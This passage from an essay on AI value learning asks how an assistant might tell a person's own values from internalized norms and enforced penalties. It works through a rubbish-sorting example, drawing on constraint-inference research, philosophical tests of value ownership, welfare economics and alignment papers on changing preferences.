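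The conclusion is right about G, but the learner would also reach it about B and C, since it assumed that neither guilt nor a liking for sorting motivated them. It would reach it too about a man whose building has no bin for unsorted rubbish. The 2019 paper describes constraints as behaviours that are "expressly forbidden or infeasible", which covers both G and this man. A robot can treat a wall and a no-entry sign alike if it has to avoid both, but an assistant has to distinguish G from the man, because he will stop sorting when a bin for unsorted rubbish arrives and G will carry on.

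Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations. Researchers therefore usually assume a known reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits. If the set did not have to be the smallest, a learner could forbid everything that the demonstrators happened not to do. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) also assumes a known reward, though its method can combine several tasks with different rewards. This assumption is reasonable for a robot arm whose task an engineer has chosen, but a household assistant is still trying to find out the householder's reward.

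Constraints and costs are also partly interchangeable in this field, as they were for G and H. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, the best behaviour for a reward *r* under constraints is also the best behaviour without constraints for the reward

*r − Ψξ∗*.

Here *Ψ* records how much each action counts towards each limit, and *ξ∗* sets the penalty for it. Learning only this modified reward by ordinary methods is unreliable, because the right penalty depends on the circumstances. A penalty of 5 on unsorted rubbish is enough to keep someone sorting in an ordinary week, but after the party it would have to be above 12. A learner that fits the penalty to ordinary weeks will therefore expect people to break the rule after parties, while one that has learned a constraint will not. Liu, Xu and colleagues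 also warn that a constraint built into the reward transfers less well to new situations.

Recent methods differ in how strictly they separate reward from penalty. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) combine expected reward and safety in a single value for each action, so that the program can trade caution against reward. This suits H better than G. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) infer shared constraints and individual preferences from the behavior of several people with different goals. If householders with different tastes all avoid the same thing, a rule is a plausible explanation. But a shared dislike would produce the same behavior, just as people avoid drinking bleach without needing a rule against it.

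Other work concerns which demonstrations to use. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) learns which regions a quadcopter must avoid from demonstrations that never enter them. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) lets the program choose where a demonstration starts and ends, to make the route reveal as much as possible about the constraint. The equivalent for G would be to arrange weeks like the last two in the table. An assistant could hardly invent a bribe or a neighbour in trouble, but it could ask her what she would do in those situations.

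These methods therefore identify what people avoid. To infer whether someone accepts a rule, a learner would need other evidence, such as whether she stops following it when the city repeals it and whether she thinks others are wrong to break it. Neither shows up in records of her own bins while the rule is in force.

### Do people stop looking at the costs?

Someone whose rule excludes a reason need not find out how big that reason is, as she would if she were weighing it. Hoeft and colleagues used this difference to test Raz's account. In 2017 they recruited 784 Americans online to choose between option A, which paid the participant 6 tokens worth 10 cents each, and option B, which paid 5. A coin toss had already determined whether another person would get 1 token from A and 5 from B, or the reverse. Participants could find out which before they chose, in some versions for free and in others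 for one cent.

About a third of participants received no further guidance. The others saw a written request from the experimenters to choose A, which was selfish, or to choose B, which was a sacrifice. The experimenters also reminded them that they were free to ignore the request.

| | No request | Asked to choose A | Asked to choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found out what the other person would get | 32% | 25% | 25% |
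| Chose A without finding out | 86% | 97% | 35% |

The last row covers only participants who did not look. The requests clearly affected what people chose, and people looked less often whichever option the experimenters asked for. Among participants who were asked to choose B but looked and found that A was better for both people, about a fifth still chose B.

Hoeft and colleagues think this supports Raz. They argue that if people were weighing the request against other considerations, being asked to make a sacrifice should not have made them less curious, because they might have learned of a reason to refuse.

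But a heavy enough weight on obeying would have the same effect. Suppose a participant cares about each of the other person's tokens half as much as her own. With no request, she prefers B by 1 token if B helps the other person, and A by 3 if A does, so she has a reason to look. If obeying is worth more than 3 tokens to her, nothing she could discover would change her choice under either request, so she has no reason to look. Only if obeying is worth between 1 and 3 tokens would she look when asked to choose B but not when asked to choose A. The economic account therefore predicts a difference between the two requests only if enough people are in this middle range, and the researchers calculated that the study had only about an even chance of detecting the difference they were looking for.

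The main result is also fragile. The drop from 32 to 25 per cent is just significant (p = 0.04), and is not significant in either the free or the paid version alone. Hoeft and colleagues did not register their hypotheses in advance. They used an experimenter's request in place of a law, which they consider a conservative choice because real laws have more authority. The request may also have produced a different motive, since participants often want to please the experimenter.

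Higher stakes would make the test sharper, as they did with G and H. If the other person stood to lose 40 dollars instead of 40 cents, someone who gave the request a fixed weight would have a reason to look again. Someone who treated the request as settling the matter would still not look, unless, like G, she had never taken the rule to exclude harm to other people from consideration.

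## When an internalized norm counts as a person's own value

G accepts the sorting rule without caring about sorting. B is harder to classify, because the designer of her assistant still needs a criterion for deciding whether her guilt of 5 is one of her own values.

Most of the criteria philosophers have proposed rely on one or more of four tests. A motive may be a person's own because it persists without enforcement, she endorses it, she acquired it in a way she would not reject, or it makes her life go better.

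We can try these tests on a bookkeeper, a wife and B. The bookkeeper's parents punished every lie she told as a child. At forty she keeps honest accounts that nobody checks, and she is glad to be honest. The wife believes a woman should defer to her husband in everything, and she defends this belief when her friends question it. Thomas Hill discussed a similar "deferential wife" in a 1973 essay on servility. Suppose B wishes she could lose her guilt.

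### Acting without enforcement

Under the enforcement-removal test, a motive counts as a person's own if it would still move her after other people lifted every external penalty. The test needs only her conduct, so nobody has to trust her account of herself. It is sensible because other people can take away only what they supply, so whatever remains after they stop enforcing a rule must come from her. When the city lifted its fine, A's motive fell from 5 to 2, and 2 correctly measured the motive that was her own.

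But compulsions also come from the person. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) discusses kleptomaniacs, whose desire to steal arises independently of anything they judge worth doing. A kleptomaniac steals without anyone making him, and he may go on stealing under threat of prison. He passes the test, as do the bookkeeper, the wife and B, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

The test can also reject a value that seems to be the person's own. For example, the Hokkaido students who feared exploitation would have looked selfish without enforcement.

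### Wanting to be moved

Under the endorsement test, a motive counts as a person's own if, on reflection, she wants it to move her. The test derives from a 1971 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. His unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants not to act on the craving. In a passage quoted on a Pomona College course page, Frankfurt writes that such an addict can meaningfully describe the craving as "a force other than his own". Frankfurt contrasts the addict with a "wanton", who has conflicting desires but no preference about which one he acts on.

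This test is attractive because it lets each person judge whether a motive is their own. It explains why the bookkeeper's honesty counts as her own value and the unwilling kleptomaniac's urge doesn't count as his, although both motives persist without enforcement. It also distinguishes B, who wants to be rid of her guilt, from C, who is content to care about sorting.

Watson objects that a desire about a desire is just one more desire. B wants to lose her guilt, but she may also wish she didn't want this, because she thinks a good citizen ought to feel guilty. It isn't obvious why her highest-order desire should represent her own view. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit herself so decisively to one desire that no further question arises. Watson finds this arbitrary, since it only rules out appealing to still higher-order desires.

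Watson replaces the hierarchy of desires with a distinction between desiring something and valuing it. In one example, a squash player who is losing humiliatingly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He sees no value in doing this, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh, but he wants to do it anyway. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends she would set out "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

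These unsupported desires can come from upbringing as well as from appetite or temper. Watson imagines someone raised to think that people should always avoid divorce, who remains averse to it even though she sees no justification for staying married. He adds that such attitudes are easy to mistake for values, because people express them in moral language ("divorce is wicked") and feel guilty when they act against them. B's guilt could come from an attitude of this kind.

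Watson also notes that a desire one doesn't value can still provide a reason to act, since frustrating it may be unpleasant. But this is a reason to get rid of the desire, and satisfying it is only one way to do so. Sorting relieves B as scratching relieves an itch. If a pill could permanently remove her guilt, she would take it and stop sorting. C would not want a pill that removed her wish to sort, because she wants the rubbish sorted, not relief.

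The wife is the strongest counterexample to the endorsement test. She approves of her deference, but she judges it by standards she learned from the people who taught her to defer. Another of Watson's examples has this problem. A man believes that his sexual inclinations are the devil's work and sees no reason to act on them. On Watson's account, the inclinations are alien to him and his disapproval represents his values. Someone who knew that a puritan school had taught him to think this way might well say that the disapproval is alien and the inclinations represent his values.

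Watson cannot ask the man or the wife to judge their values from a neutral standpoint, because he argues that there isn't one. On his view, a person can reject some of her principles only from the standpoint of others that she keeps, and if she gave up all of them she would have no standpoint left. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* argues that if a person's values deserve precedence over her desires, she should be able to give persuasive reasons for holding them. Unless Watson supplies a way to evaluate these reasons, he has moved the regress from desires to values without ending it.

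### How she came to have it

In 1991, the philosopher John Christman proposed a historical test, which looks at how the person acquired the motive. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she paid attention to its development and did not resist it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. She must also be able to think about this process without self-deception or anything that impairs her reflection.

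The argument for looking at history is that a test of present attitudes cannot detect manipulation that changes those attitudes too. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman love sorting and also makes her glad that she loves it. She now endorses sorting just as C does. If we still think that C's value is her own and this woman's isn't, the reason must be a difference in how they came to value sorting.

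The philosopher Jon Elster described a less dramatic way for this to happen in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. An adaptive preference is one that a person forms, without noticing, because she can't have the alternative. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to be content with what is possible, which he thinks is compatible with autonomy. If the wife grew up where women could not earn a living, her preference for deference may be adaptive in this sense.

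But every value has a social origin. C may have learned to care about rubbish from a cartoon she watched at six, when she was too young to evaluate it. If childhood influence disqualifies a value, hardly anyone has values of their own. A defender therefore has to separate acceptable influences from unacceptable ones, which is hard to do in the bookkeeper's case. She thinks her parents were cruel, she would have resisted if she could, and she would never treat her own children that way. Read strictly, the 1991 test implies that her honesty isn't her own, which seems wrong.

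Christman later shifted the emphasis to whether a person feels alienated from a motive when she reflects on how she came to have it. The bookkeeper passes, because she can deplore the punishments and still be glad of her honesty. This version is more plausible, but it is close to the endorsement test, with the motive's history added to what the person reflects on. The wife may pass as well, since she thinks her mother brought her up properly. To conclude that she fails, we have to say that her upbringing impaired her judgement, which requires some standard other than her own judgement.

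### Whether it makes her life go better

The welfare test treats a norm as a person's own if living by it makes her life go better. This appeals to anyone who wants to act on her behalf, because the aim is to do her good, wherever her motives came from. B's norm fails the test once the fine has gone, because she gets −4 by sorting, whereas without her guilt she would leave the rubbish unsorted and get 0.

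We have to compare her life with the norm to a life without it. If we take her guilt as given and ask only whether she should sort, sorting is better by 1, but by the same reasoning it would be better to obey any guilt that was painful enough.

Suppose the bookkeeper discovers that her employer is defrauding his customers. She reports him, loses her job and never finds another as good. Honesty has made her poorer and lonelier, but nobody would conclude that it was never her value. People make sacrifices for what they care about, so a test that excluded a value whenever it required sacrifice would miss the values they hold most firmly. The test can also wrongly count a norm as a person's own value. A man may eat well only because his grandmother instilled in him a dread of waste. The dread keeps him healthy, but he would love to be free of it.

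A defender can reply that the bookkeeper's life went better because she kept her integrity. That may be true, but integrity is good for her at least partly because she values it, so the defender is already relying on a view about which values are hers.

### Where the tests disagree

| Test | Bookkeeper's honesty | Wife's deference | B's unwanted guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence: she would act on it without enforcement | hers | hers | hers |
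| Endorsement: she wants it to move her | hers | hers | not hers |
| History: she would not reject how she acquired it | not hers, if she would have resisted the punishments | hers by her own judgement; not hers if her upbringing impaired that judgement | not hers, if she resents how her mother instilled it |
| Welfare: her life goes better with it | usually hers; not hers once it costs her the job | depends on the marriage and the alternatives | not hers, since it costs her 4 |

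Endorsement gives the most believable answers for the bookkeeper and B, and it does so for the right reason: the bookkeeper is glad of her motive and B isn't. If a designer has to enter 5 or 0 for this version of B, the endorsement test supports 0. It would support 5 if B thought her guilt was a proper response to a real duty, even though she would act the same way.

For the wife, the other tests reach a different answer only by using a standard that she doesn't share. That standard may be correct, but people in power have often dismissed the values of those they disapproved of as the product of bad upbringing. A test that lets an outsider do this needs better evidence than the outsider's disapproval. Elster's account suggests some evidence to look for, since a preference that merely adapted to a lack of options tends to reverse when the options return, whereas one based on experience tends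 to last. If the wife had her own income, and knew women who lived differently and were happy, she might stop defending deference. If she didn't stop, the claim that she had merely adapted would be weaker, though not refuted, because some habits of mind persist after their causes are gone.

Some people give no stable answer. Watson allows that a person's standpoint may contain conflicts she cannot resolve, and that in extreme cases having more than one standpoint amounts to having none. B might want to be rid of her guilt on collection day but be proud of it when she reads about landfill. If neither mood represents her better than the other, it is not well defined whether the guilt is her own, and asking her more often would show only that she is divided.

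### Which D to believe

D differs from the bookkeeper, the wife and B because the motive in question is one she used to have. In the lasting case, her assistant should keep paying 4 for a sorted collection if her earlier value of 5 counts, and stop if her present value of 2 counts.

The case for using D's present value is that only the present D exists, so nobody is left to be disappointed if the assistant ignores the 5. Adults don't usually think they owe it to their eight-year-old selves to become train drivers, and they would resent an assistant that kept steering them towards that job. People are entitled to change their minds, and someone who holds them to their old values treats every change as damage.

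The reply is that D didn't change her mind the way the would-be train driver did. She learned nothing new about rubbish or her own tastes. A charge made her stop thinking of sorting as worth doing. If an advertiser had produced the same change by wearing down her attention, we would hesitate to call the 2 her considered view. But her original 5 may have been no more considered, since she might have picked it up from a neighbour. Preferring the earlier value just because it came first would also give no guidance in the case of the woman who grew up under the fine.

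A compromise is to ask which value D would choose if she knew both. She seems well placed to answer because she remembers sorting gladly and knows what it is like not to bother. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some experiences, such as having a first child, change people so much that they cannot know in advance what their new lives will be like, but a fine for unsorted rubbish does not usually change people that much.

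This choice is difficult because whoever makes it already has some values. A woman who values sorting at 5 may be horrified at the thought of caring less, but if her value later drops to 2, she may find her old enthusiasm slightly embarrassing. Knowing about both states doesn't tell her which to judge from. If D, now at 2, also thinks that the fine spoiled something, then her earlier and present selves both favour the 5, and their agreement is informative. If she says that she has stopped caring and doesn't miss it, they disagree, and the question remains open.

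Richard Pettigrew suggests a way to avoid choosing between them in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person at different times as something like a group of people, and has her decide by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. If the earlier D gets a weight of *w* and the present D gets the rest, the average value of sorting is

*5w + 2(1 − w)*.

This is more than 4 only if *w* is above two thirds, so the earlier D must count for more than twice as much as the present one to change the decision. With equal weights the average is 3.5, and the assistant should cancel the collection.

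The formula makes the disagreement precise but doesn't determine the weights. It also requires the two numbers to be on the same scale, as they are assumed to be in the example. One reason to give past selves some weight is that they often sacrificed for later ones. A woman who saved for forty years to see Japan seems to have some claim on how her retired self spends the money. The earlier D has no such claim, because her sorting left nothing for the later D. Future selves matter more if the change is reversible. For example, an assistant that signs a ten-year contract while the fine is in force should consider that D may value sorting at 5 for most of those years.

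Watson also describes desires that colour a person's judgement while they last, so that she calls something worthwhile during the desire but regrets it before and afterwards. A fine might similarly make sorting look like a mere expense for as long as she faces the charge. If D recovers after the repeal and regrets having seen sorting that way, we have a reason to discount the 2. In the lasting case she does not recover and perhaps feels no regret, so we lack this reason.

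### Costs that may not be real

Economists have a version of the same dispute, because they infer people's costs and values from their choices and then use these estimates to judge policies. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to avoid any claim about what a person really values. They say that someone unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available, and they count *x* as better for her only in that case, so their criterion never overrules her choices.

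The criterion gives no answer for D. She used to sort without a fine and now doesn't, so she unambiguously chooses neither. An economist could get an answer by excluding the choices she made after the fine, but would need some reason to think that those choices represent her less well, and whether they do was the original question. For B, the criterion gives an answer that may be wrong. If she sorts every week, she unambiguously chooses sorting, even though she longs to be free of the guilt that makes her do it.

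Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Rationalizations and mistakes*, consider behaviour that fits standard economic theory only if the economist adds a cost to the person's utility function. Such a cost may be an actual loss to her or just a modelling device with no bearing on her welfare, which they call normative ambiguity.

Goldin and Reck's main example is saving for retirement. American employers often enrol workers in a pension plan at a default contribution rate, and many workers never change it. To explain this by the cost of opting out, an economist has to infer a very large cost. Figures in a 2018 draft of their *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* imply about $2,000 for filling in a form. The draft finds that the best policy depends on whether the real part of this cost is above or below a threshold of 6 to 9 per cent, or about $120 to $180. If it is below, the employer should get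 workers to make an active choice, and if it is above, the employer should pick the default that the fewest workers will want to leave. Goldin and Reck conclude that within a broad class of models, nobody can determine the best policy without settling how much of the cost is real.

*The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401k Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov) also finds that the best default depends on which theory explains the workers' inertia and on which of their choices an economist considers relevant to welfare.

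B's guilt is ambiguous in the same way. Her choices show that it moves her as much as a loss of 5 would, but only a share *q* of this may be a real loss to her, perhaps because she dreads the guilt more than she would mind it when it came. Sorting takes an effort of 4 and not sorting is a real loss of 5*q*, so she is better off sorting only if *q* is above 0.8. Her behaviour is the same at every value of *q*. The effort of 4 may also overstate her real loss, since someone who puts off a five-minute job all week may not suffer much when she finally does it.

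However, the guilt may hurt B by exactly 5 without reflecting one of her values. She may disown it, like the addict's withdrawal symptoms. An economist who establishes that the guilt hurts her has shown that relieving it would do her good, but both sorting and the pill would relieve it.

### Putting a price on shame and pride

In *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022) tried to measure these feelings in money, through experiments on exercise and charitable behaviour. In the exercise experiment, members of a YMCA gym stated how much they would pay to have their attendance publicly recognised, or to avoid recognition, for each number of visits they might make. Public recognition motivated people in all the experiments, but it made high performers significantly better off and low performers significantly worse off.

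An earlier version of the study, *The Deadweight Loss of Social Recognition* (2019), reported that recognition raised gym attendance by 17 to 23 per cent over a month. It also estimated that if the YMCA recognised all its members this way, they would lose more to shame than they gained in pride. A designer who saw only the rise in attendance might conclude that everyone had come to value exercise more. The later *Replication Report* reproduced the results of a separate experiment, in which people worked at a task, and found only minor problems.

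These prices reflect the effect of being seen by others, so they measure something closer to an open penalty than to B's private guilt. The method also assumes that the amount someone will pay to avoid a situation shows how much it would hurt her. Dmitry Taubinsky, who worked on the study, has since helped show why this assumption can fail.

Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, illustrate the problem with a woman called Norma, an example they take from Kőszegi and Rabin. Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would feel guilty about leaving her friend with nothing, so she always splits it equally. She fervently wants someone else to take the decision out of her hands and give her everything. But she would refuse an offer to hand the decision to someone who will do this, because she would feel responsible for accepting, so none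 of her choices can reveal what she wants.

B may be like Norma. One way to tell her from C was to offer both women a move to a town without a sorting scheme, assuming B would pay to go. But B might feel that moving to escape her duty was as bad as neglecting it. Moving would then give her a guilt of 5, while staying would take an effort of 4, so she would stay. If her employer transferred her to that town, she would feel no guilt and would be better off by 4. An observer who relied on her refusal would classify her with C.

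Suppose a person's utility is *U(X, x)* when she picks option *x* from the set of options *X*. Adding any function *W(X)* that depends only on the set raises or lowers the utility of every option in it by the same amount, so she makes the same choice. Her choices therefore carry no information about *W*, which we need to know if a policy is going to change the set. Bernheim and colleagues prove that letting people choose between sets doesn't solve the problem in general, because that choice can itself arouse feelings.

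The researchers address this problem by asking people how they feel as well as observing what they choose. In an online experiment, participants divided small sums with a partner. In one decision, for example, they could split $4 evenly or keep it all. In other rounds, a computer chose the split, or participants could accept a payment to opt out without their partner learning of the decision. After each round, they rated seven reactions from 1 to 5, including guilt, pride and satisfaction with the money. The researchers used participants' choices to estimate how much weight each reaction carried, then applied these weights to the feelings participants reported when the computer decided.

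Participants were better off with any allocation when the computer chose it than when they chose it themselves. The difference was larger for selfish allocations, so their own choices exaggerated how much they preferred a fair one. An economist who looked only at those choices could conclude that someone would rather receive the fair allocation when she would rather receive the selfish one. Opting out did not give an accurate price for an opportunity to share either, and usually understated how much people benefited from it.

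In a survey by Bernheim and colleagues, people expected to feel worse about avoiding a charity's request through their own action than about missing it because of circumstances. Avoiding a collector may therefore make people feel bad in itself. This casts some doubt on the earlier estimate that a door-to-door fund-raiser left potential donors worse off, since that estimate was based on people's efforts to avoid the collector.

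The new method has its own controversial premise, that people ultimately want only certain states of mind. It can count B's guilt as a real harm wherever the guilt came from, and by its standard nothing would be wrong with the wife's marriage as long as she felt content. The method fits C less well. Suppose the city sends her sorted rubbish to landfill and she never finds out. Her feelings don't change, so by this measure she has lost nothing, even though she wanted the rubbish recycled.

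## Which separation a value learner should target

Once the city lifts the fine, each householder's assistant has to decide whether to go on sorting. The rule stays on the books, and sorting still takes an effort of 4. The decision depends on what the designer has built the assistant to learn, and there are at least five options:

- Under enforcement removal, the assistant subtracts whatever part of its owner's motivation disappears when enforcement does, and serves the rest.
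- Under endorsement, it serves the motives that she wants to be moved by.
- Under restoration, it serves the motives she had before the penalty.
- Under separate norms, it learns her preferences and her community's norms as different things, and respects a norm while it is in force.
- Under response learning, it learns no split, only how people's conduct changes with enforcement, norms and context.

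The verdicts in the table rest on three assumptions: B wants to be rid of her guilt, residents still disapprove of people who don't sort, and an assistant that only predicts conduct will do whatever it expects its owner to do. The last column gives the advice B would get about moving to the town that has no sorting scheme.

| Target | A | B | C | D, if the change in her is reversible | D, if the change in her is lasting | Advice to B about moving |
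|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement removal | stop | sort | sort | sort | stop | stay |
| Endorsement | stop | sort, to spare her the guilt | sort | sort | sort if she regrets the change, otherwise stop | move |
| Restoration | stop | sort | sort | sort | sort | stay |
| Separate norms | sort | sort | sort | sort | sort | move if her guilt is part of the norm, stay if it is a preference |
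| Response learning | stop | sort | sort | sort | stop | none |

B's assistant sorts under every target. Even if it doesn't count her guilt among her values, it has a reason to sort, because an unsorted bin would make her feel guilty. The choice of target changes what the assistant does for B only when she could escape the guilt. In that case, an assistant that follows enforcement removal or restoration treats her guilt like C's endorsement and advises her to stay, which leaves her worse off by 4.

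### Ending enforcement and nothing else

To use enforcement removal, the learner needs records of a person's conduct with and without the fine, and an independent estimate of the effort. It also has to assume that nothing else the person responds to changes when enforcement ends. If this is false, the learner can mistake lawfulness for fear. For example, G follows the local rules wherever she lives and has never worried about the fine. If the city repeals the rule together with the fine, she stops sorting, as A does, and a learner that compares the two periods will wrongly infer that G feared the fine too.

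The learner can avoid this mistake by observing a city that drops the fine but keeps the rule, because A then stops sorting and G continues. But it can still misjudge people who follow a rule only if others do. Suppose a householder doesn't care about the fine and values sorting at 6 multiplied by the share of the city that sorts. While everyone sorts, her log-odds are 6 − 4 = 2. If half the city stops when the fine ends, they fall to 3 − 4 = −1. The learner will infer that the fine had a weight of 3 for her, as it did for A.

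The city could distinguish her from A by exempting only the two of them from the fine. She would keep sorting because the share of people who sort would hardly change, while A would stop without the fine. A city is unlikely to run this experiment for a household assistant, but a researcher might find a natural one, such as a district exempted from the fine by an administrative error.

### Asking people which motives they want

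A learner that tests for endorsement needs different data, mainly what a person says about her own motives when she has time to reflect. Of the ownership tests, endorsement gave the most believable results for B and the bookkeeper. The objection is that norms also shape what people say about themselves, so if the learner asks B about her guilt, her answer may be another product of her upbringing.

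Evidence suggests that people are unreliable about their own reasons. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) discusses patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected to treat epilepsy. Experimenters can give one reason for an action to the right hemisphere and a different one to the left, which handles language. When asked why they are acting, these patients confidently make up a reason that fits what the left hemisphere saw. Healthy people's self-reports also depend on the setting. In an experiment by Schwarz and Clore, people rated their whole lives as less satisfying just after writing about bad memories.

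*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* argues that people can't reason their way out of a norm they have absorbed through repetition. If so, B could reflect for a year, decide that her guilt is pointless and still feel it. The designer therefore has reason to ask her, because her conduct would never reveal that she had changed her mind. But her rejection of the guilt could also come from a norm, perhaps one she picked up from friends who think guilt is unhealthy.

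A designer can reduce the problem by having the assistant ask at different times and in different settings, and by comparing the answers with choices that require giving something up. If B says on collection day, on holiday and after reading about landfill that she would rather not feel guilty, and she would pay for a pill to remove the guilt, her answer probably doesn't depend on the setting. This check fails for the deferential wife, who has heard the same view of marriage in every setting she knows. An assistant that relies on endorsement will therefore help her defer, and its designer has to accept that or add another standard.

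### Going back to before the fine

Restoration needs a record from before the fine, which an assistant often won't have. It also assumes that the earlier motive has more authority than the present one, and this assumption matters most for D in the lasting case.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study assistants whose owners' wants can change, partly because of what the assistants do. They replace the single reward function with a family of functions *R_θ*, where *θ* stands for the person's state of mind. Each of the assistant's actions can change both the world and *θ*. They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

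D's situation is a small example. A week of sorting is worth 1 by her earlier values and −2 by her present ones. Not sorting is worth 0 by either, so no policy is best by both. An engineer could include D's state of mind in the assistant's description of the world, as the defender of true rewards did with the fine. Carroll and colleagues point out that the engineer still has to choose which state of mind to use when evaluating the outcome.

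Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to make that choice. Restoration is closest to the one they call "initial reward", which judges everything by what the person wanted at the start. This can still go wrong, even though an assistant would gain nothing by changing wants that it will never consult. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who will hate the life once he has it. An assistant that goes by his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he is. Similarly, an assistant that goes on sorting for D leaves her worse off by 2 every week, judged by what she now values.

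The starting point may also be bad. If the assistant first met D while the fine was in force, her initial value is 2, and the assistant would treat any recovery as a departure from what she wants.

Another of the eight objectives evaluates each moment by what the person would have wanted at that time if the assistant had never existed. A designer could apply this to the fine by asking how much D would value sorting today if the city had never fined anyone. The answer may be less than 5, since people also lose interest without being fined. Nobody can observe that version of D, but a similar city without a fine would show how interest changed on average. The four day-care centres without a fine served as this kind of comparison in Haifa.

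Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule. The assistant may act only if the result scores at least as high as inaction on every reward function the person could have. For D, what the rule allows depends on what counts as inaction. If inaction means leaving the rubbish unsorted, the assistant can't sort it, because sorting ranks lower under her present values. If inaction means letting an existing contract for sorted collection run on, the assistant can't cancel the contract, because cancelling ranks lower under her earlier values.

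An assistant that holds on to someone's old values may also influence her present ones. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this with three quantities. *V* is the set of values a user holds, *M* is her assistant's record of them, and *E* is the set of values that would suit her social environment best. In the simplest version, their rates of change are

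*dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)* and *dM/dt = λ(V − M)*.

The assistant pulls the user towards its record of her with strength *α*, she learns from her environment at rate *w*, and the assistant updates its record at rate *λ*. Suppose that the environment changes at a steady speed *v*, and that the user and the assistant end up moving at the same speed. By the second equation, the assistant's record is then *v/λ* behind the user. Putting this into the first equation gives the distance between the user and the environment:

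*(v/w)(1 + α/λ)*.

Without the assistant's pull, the distance would be *v/w*. The default settings have *α* and *λ* both at 0.1, so the pull doubles it.

She may not notice, because the distance between her and her assistant is *v/λ* however strong the pull, and the model assumes that people stop using an assistant only when it no longer matches them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. When they simulated a sudden large change in norms, people whose assistants had a weak pull recovered quickly, while those whose assistants had a strong pull stayed badly adapted and kept using them.

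Restoration corresponds to a *λ* of 0, where the assistant never updates its record. If the environment changes once and then stays the same, the user settles where the two pulls balance. With *α* at 0.1 and *w* at its default of 0.05, she moves only a third of the way to the new values.

Whether this is bad for her depends on the change. The model treats *E* as the right place to be, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish healthy changes from harmful ones, such as the erosion of human rights protections. If D's loss of interest in sorting is a harm, an assistant that pulls her back towards 5 is protecting her. To remedy the trap, they suggest an assistant that pulls less when the user is far from what her environment favours. This assistant would stop protecting D just as the fine began to change her.

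### Treating norms as a separate thing to learn

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person's preferences are the wrong target. People construct their preferences from values, reasons and norms, so preferences are evidence about these things, not the foundation. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, including oppressive or addictive ones. When that happens, the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, and the preferences themselves don't determine which set an assistant should serve.

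They propose that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, which for a household assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. They think current training methods already do something like this. Companies usually train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers. These people mostly judge how helpful or harmless an answer is, not how much they would like to have it themselves, so the system learns a standard for answers. It still has to learn what each user wants, but as a separate task.

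A good assistant, on this account, doesn't pretend to be certain about what someone wants. It leaves hard choices to her, lets her values develop without manipulating them, and takes other people's interests into account. So it would not pick a number for D. It could tell her that the rule still applies although the fine has ended, remind her that she used to sort without being made to, and ask what she would like to do. This seems right for a decision she makes once, but it would be tiresome every week, and the reminder could itself influence her answer.

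An assistant must learn what the norms are before it can follow them. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* calls a behaviour normative when a shared, conventional pattern of approval and disapproval among strangers encourages it. A learner can observe such a pattern without watching anyone comply. Someone who tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately doesn't punish the prime minister, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave. An assistant could learn the sorting norm in the same way, from what residents say about people who don't sort, even though nobody sees the bins. If it inferred constraints from conduct alone, it could not tell G from a man with no bin for unsorted rubbish, but it could if it heard complaints about people who break the rule.

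By this definition, the law and the norm can each exist without the other. If residents stopped caring about sorting while the rule remained law, the norm would have lapsed, and an assistant that respects only norms people still hold would stop sorting for A. If the city repealed the rule but people still disapproved of unsorted bins, the assistant would keep sorting.

The case for having A's assistant sort against her own preference is clearest when many households are like hers. Suppose the city has 1,001 of them, and each household that sorts saves every other household 0.01 in landfill costs. If they all sort, each gets 2 + 10 − 4 = 8. Any one household could gain 2 by stopping, so an assistant that serves only its owner's values will stop. If every assistant does this, every household ends up with 0.

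The same reasoning suggests how to reject a bad norm. This target needs a way to do so, because a learner that respects whatever norm is in force would have respected segregation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want norms that people could agree to on fair terms, or that an assistant can justify to each person affected on grounds that person could not reasonably reject. Where no agreement exists, designers could ask what people would agree to if they negotiated. The sorting rule passes this test in the example, since each household gives up 4 and gets back 10 from the others. If the city secretly burned all the rubbish together, each household would give up 4 and get only its own satisfaction in return, so A could reasonably reject the rule.

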